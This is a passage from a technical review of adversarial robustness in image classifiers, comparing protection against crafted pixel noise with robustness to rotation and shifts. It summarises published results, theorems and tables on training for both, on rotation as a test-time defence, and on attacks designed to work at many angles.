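The closest evidence concerns JPEG compression, which works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid that rotates with the picture. Woehrer found that some networks had learned to estimate a picture's rotation from this grid. Woehrer then blurred away the original grid and added a false one at 20° to the content. Two networks followed the false grid on 97% of pictures, although they still chose the correct quarter of the circle about 90% of the time. Saving each training picture again after rotating it largely fixed the problem, and at most 6% of predictions then followed the false grid.

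A 20° error is modest, but nobody had optimised the grid to cause errors. An attacker who knew the energy function could use its gradient to alter a picture so that a wrong orientation has lower energy. Pictures with two candidate orientations of nearly equal energy would need the smallest change. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues report testing this attack. The two checks that Lindner and colleagues added might not stop it, because both rely on the score that the attacker manipulates.

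## Whether protection against noise and protection against rotation can be combined

An image can be both rotated and covered by a faint noise pattern, but most of the defences above address only one of these problems. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether protection against noise carries over to rotation. They applied the same rotations and shifts to test images for ordinary networks and for networks given per-image adversarial training against ℓ∞ noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

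| Pictures and training | Unchanged | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, against noise | 98.7 | 72.0 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, against noise | 80.2 | 21.0 | 59.0 | 6.0 |

The fall from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST comes from the shifts, so it doesn't show a severe conflict between the two protections. Under rotation alone, the noise-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network was less accurate even on unchanged pictures. Of the pictures that each network got right when unchanged, 26% stayed right at every angle with noise training and 27% without it.

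Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, found a clearer drawback to noise training on ImageNet. A noise-trained network correctly classified 51.0% of pictures under rotations of up to 10° either way, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary network. Much of this gap existed before rotation (62.4% against 76.1%), but the noise-trained network also lost a larger share of its correct answers, 18% compared with 10%. Noise training therefore seems to give no real protection against rotation, and sometimes makes a network slightly more sensitive to it.

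Engstrom and colleagues also added crafted noise to images they had already rotated and shifted, and the combined drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate drops. For example, if noise alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50.

### Toy models of the conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one artificial task, a classifier can have hardly any resistance to both kinds of change at once. In this task, the label y is +1 or −1, and each "picture" consists of one strong value and d weak ones. The strong value has mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Each weak value has mean ηy, where η = α/√d, and standard deviation 1.

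If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. The sign of the strong value gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The sum of the weak values is equally accurate, because it has an average of 200y and a standard deviation of 100. Noise that changes every value by 2η = 0.04 hardly affects the strong value, but it can shift the sum by 400, which moves its average from 200y to −200y. A classifier that resists noise must therefore rely on the strong value.

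Rotations and shifts can move the strong value to any of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels each way, N is 49. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all N positions and adding up the rest, but then noise defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier satisfies

(error under noise + error under rotation and shift) / 2 ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks as N grows. For large N, no classifier does much better than one that always gives the same label.

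The proof depends on a network being unable to find the strong value once it has moved. A value near 1 does not stand out among thousands of values with a standard deviation of 1. But a wheel in a photograph still looks like a wheel after it has moved, so a network can search for it. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their task is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that such failures are inevitable.

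In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let the attacker move the strong value and then add noise to the same picture. They prove, for a nearly identical task, that no linear classifier can be right more than half the time against this attack, although one can exceed 99% accuracy on unaltered data. The theorem does not cover deep networks.

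Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, consider random rotations instead of the worst one. In their model, the strong value sits at the centre of the picture, so rotation leaves it in place and rearranges only the weak values. It matches the label with probability p. If S is the accuracy under random rotation, they prove that

accuracy under noise ≤ 1 − S · (1 − p)/p.

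With p = 0.6, a classifier that is right on 90% of rotated pictures can be right on at most 40% of noisy ones. Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high does not follow for every p. A classifier that uses only the central value is right with probability p under either change, so with p = 0.95 it reaches 95% on both. The conflict in this model is serious only when the central value is unreliable.

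### Training for both

Kamath and colleagues ran experiments that are more informative than their theorem. They trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, using rotations by any angle and noise of up to 8 levels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Upright | Upright with noise | Randomly turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotation | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
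| Noise | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Rotation, then noise | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Noise, then rotation | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Noise on turned pictures | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotation, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training for noise and rotation one after the other failed because the later training erased the benefit of the earlier training. Training for both at once gave some protection against each but greatly reduced accuracy on upright pictures. The last row uses a curriculum, which starts with easier changes, then widens the range of rotations and raises the noise limit each time training moves to smaller weight adjustments. This worked better than starting at full difficulty, but the network was still about 20 points worse on rotated pictures than one trained only on rotation.

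Kamath and colleagues also report that each protection declines steadily as training strengthens the other. As they widened the range of rotations in training, the average distance from an upright test picture to the decision boundary shrank, and noise of only 2 levels fooled the networks more often. The same happened in networks with rotated copies of their filters. At 8 levels, though, a network without noise training has almost no resistance to lose, and in the table, networks lost less than one point on turned pictures after noise training. The drawbacks of training for both at once are much better established than any harm one protection does to the other.

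For each picture, Tramèr and Boneh trained their networks on either noise or a rotation with a shift, whichever gave the higher loss. When the attacker could choose either change, the CIFAR-10 network classified 65.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 71.0% for a specialised network facing only noise. On MNIST, the result was 83.8%, compared with a best possible 91.4% if combining the protections had not reduced accuracy.

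They also point out a way to avoid part of this drawback. Rotation leaves black corners in a CIFAR-10 picture, so a program could send pictures with black areas to a rotation-trained network and the rest to a noise-trained one. But an attacker could rotate a picture and add noise, and the program would then send it to the rotation-trained network, which has no resistance to noise.

An attacker gains from combining noise with rotations and shifts even when the total distortion allowed is fixed. Tramèr and Boneh allowed mixes such as half the range of rotations and shifts with half the noise limit, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Rowe and colleagues allowed the full amount of both. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with the noise added after the rotation and shift.

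| Training | Unchanged | Noise | Rotation and shift | Either, attacker's choice | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The worse of the two | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both together | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Alternating | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

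Training on the worse of the two changes appears to work when the changes are tested separately, but not when an attacker combines them. Noise lowered this network's accuracy by 34 points, and rotation with shift lowered it by 7. Adding the two drops predicts 43% accuracy under both changes, but the actual accuracy was 14%. Adding the drops can therefore badly underestimate the damage when a network has never seen both changes in one picture.

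Alternating training applies noise, rotation with shift, or both, chosen at random for each training picture. It did better against the combination than training on the combination alone, and its 35% accuracy is fairly close to the additive prediction of 42%. The true accuracies may be lower, because the attack selects the most harmful rotation before adding noise, and a different angle might do more harm once the noise is present.

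New kinds of attack can also appear after a classifier is in use. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a network against four changes in sequence: ℓ2 noise, smooth pixel displacement, ℓ∞ noise and a change of colours. They did not test rotation, but displacement also moves pixels. When they fine-tuned the network on ℓ∞ noise alone, its accuracy under displacement fell from 54.5% to 11.2%, a loss similar to the forgetting that Kamath and colleagues found.

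Their remedy adds a term to the loss,

λ · average of [ max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ],

where h gives the network's raw scores, x′ is an altered copy of the picture x, and λ sets the weight of the term. It penalises any change that moves the scores far, even if the label survives. With this term, accuracy under displacement fell only from 61.5% to 47.3%. When fine-tuning also revisited the earlier changes, the final network was right on 34.9% of pictures under the worst of all four. Training from the start on the worst of the four gave 37.4% but took more than twice as long.

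Designing a model to handle rotation does not remove the need for noise protection. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) describes a rotation-equivariant model for quantum computers that was still vulnerable to noise. The paper traces part of the weakness to one group of features, and suppressing them made the model more robust without augmentation.

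### Turning a picture to remove the effect of noise

Rotation can also serve as a defence. In early experiments, turning an adversarial example by as little as one degree could restore the right label. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a one-degree turn moves about 95% of the pixels by more than half a pixel. If a pattern's signs change from one pixel to the next, the turn misaligns most of them with the weights they were meant to exploit. In the linear example with 150,528 weights, if neighbouring weights had unrelated signs, the turn would reduce the pattern's effect on the score from about 1,505 to about 80.

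*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that makes several slightly altered copies of a picture, computes the network's internal features for each, realigns the features and averages them. The main version shifts the copies, but rotating them also made ResNet-50 more accurate on ImageNet pictures with crafted noise, at every noise strength tested. Shifts suit the method better because convolutional layers are equivariant to them but not to rotation.

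An attacker who expects the picture to turn can prepare for it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method expectation over transformation. Instead of raising the loss for one fixed picture, the program looks for

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ξ of the average over t of L(t(x + v)),

where t is a random rotation or other change. At each step, it draws several changes, computes the gradient for each altered copy and averages them. Detail that works at only one angle cancels out, while detail that works at many angles remains. The researchers applied the same principle to the surface of a three-dimensional object and printed a toy turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints. A random turn is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who knows about it.

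*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) averages gradients over copies of an image with randomly changed perspective. The resulting noise transfers better to other models because the changes make it less dependent on details that matter to only one network.

For universal perturbations, the attacker only has to average over pictures as well as rotations. In the closest measurement, by Park, Wei and colleagues, universal patterns withstood sideways shifts better than perturbations made for single pictures. A small turn should also disturb the large shapes in these patterns less than fine detail. A one-degree turn is therefore probably a weaker defence against a universal pattern than against a perturbation made for a single picture, but results on shifts do not establish how quickly the fooling rate falls as the angle grows.

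Rotating a picture to counter noise also conflicts with rotation invariance. If a classifier's label for a picture never changes with the angle, even when the picture contains noise, rotating a noisy picture cannot restore its correct label. The defence works only because most classifiers are sensitive to rotation, so training them to tolerate rotation should make the defence less effective.

### Whether the noise turns with the picture

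All these rotations turn the finished picture, including the noise. A pattern that comes from the camera behaves differently. If T is the rotation, x the upright scene and v the pattern, the two cases are

T(x + v) = T x + T v (someone turns the finished picture),

T x + v (the scene or the camera turns before the exposure).

Suppose a camera's sensor adds vertical stripes. Rotating the finished picture by 90° makes the stripes horizontal. If a car instead rolls onto its side in front of the camera, the car turns but the stripes stay vertical. Rotating that picture to set the car upright gives x + T⁻¹v, in which the car looks normal and the stripes are horizontal. A program that corrects orientation therefore also rotates the camera's pattern, which might weaken the pattern's effect unless the attacker designed it to work at many angles.

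When an attacker can choose new noise for each picture, adding it after the rotation is at least as effective as adding it before. The interpolation used in rotation only averages neighbouring values, so the rotated noise stays within the original ℓ∞ limit, and the attacker could have added it directly. Hsiung and colleagues measured the difference between the two orders on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 10° and noise of up to 4 levels. The table gives the percentage of initially correctly classified pictures that the attack made the network misclassify.

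| Training | Rotation, then noise | Noise, then rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Noise | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Six kinds of change | 60.8 | 56.5 |

For the noise-trained network, the order of noise and rotation made a difference of eight points. Part of this may come from the search, which chose the two changes one at a time. When noise came first, the search computed it for the upright picture, before choosing the angle.

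The network in the last row trained on noise, rotation and four changes of colour and brightness, applied one after another. It did no better than the noise-trained network against noise and rotation alone. It was clearly better only when the attack also changed the colours and brightness. With all six changes, it classified 11.8% of pictures correctly, compared with 2.8% for the noise-trained network.

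These tests used noise crafted for each picture. The smoothing experiments of Li, Rimanic and colleagues combined ordinary random noise with rotation, and a rotation attack lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by about eight points. But random noise changes with every copy of an image, so these results tell us little about a fixed pattern. A universal pattern in a camera also cannot adapt to each scene. A perfectly rotation-invariant classifier gives a rotated image with the pattern added, T x + v, the same label as the original image with the pattern rotated the opposite way, x + T⁻¹v. The pattern would therefore have to mislead the classifier in every orientation it might have relative to the scene.
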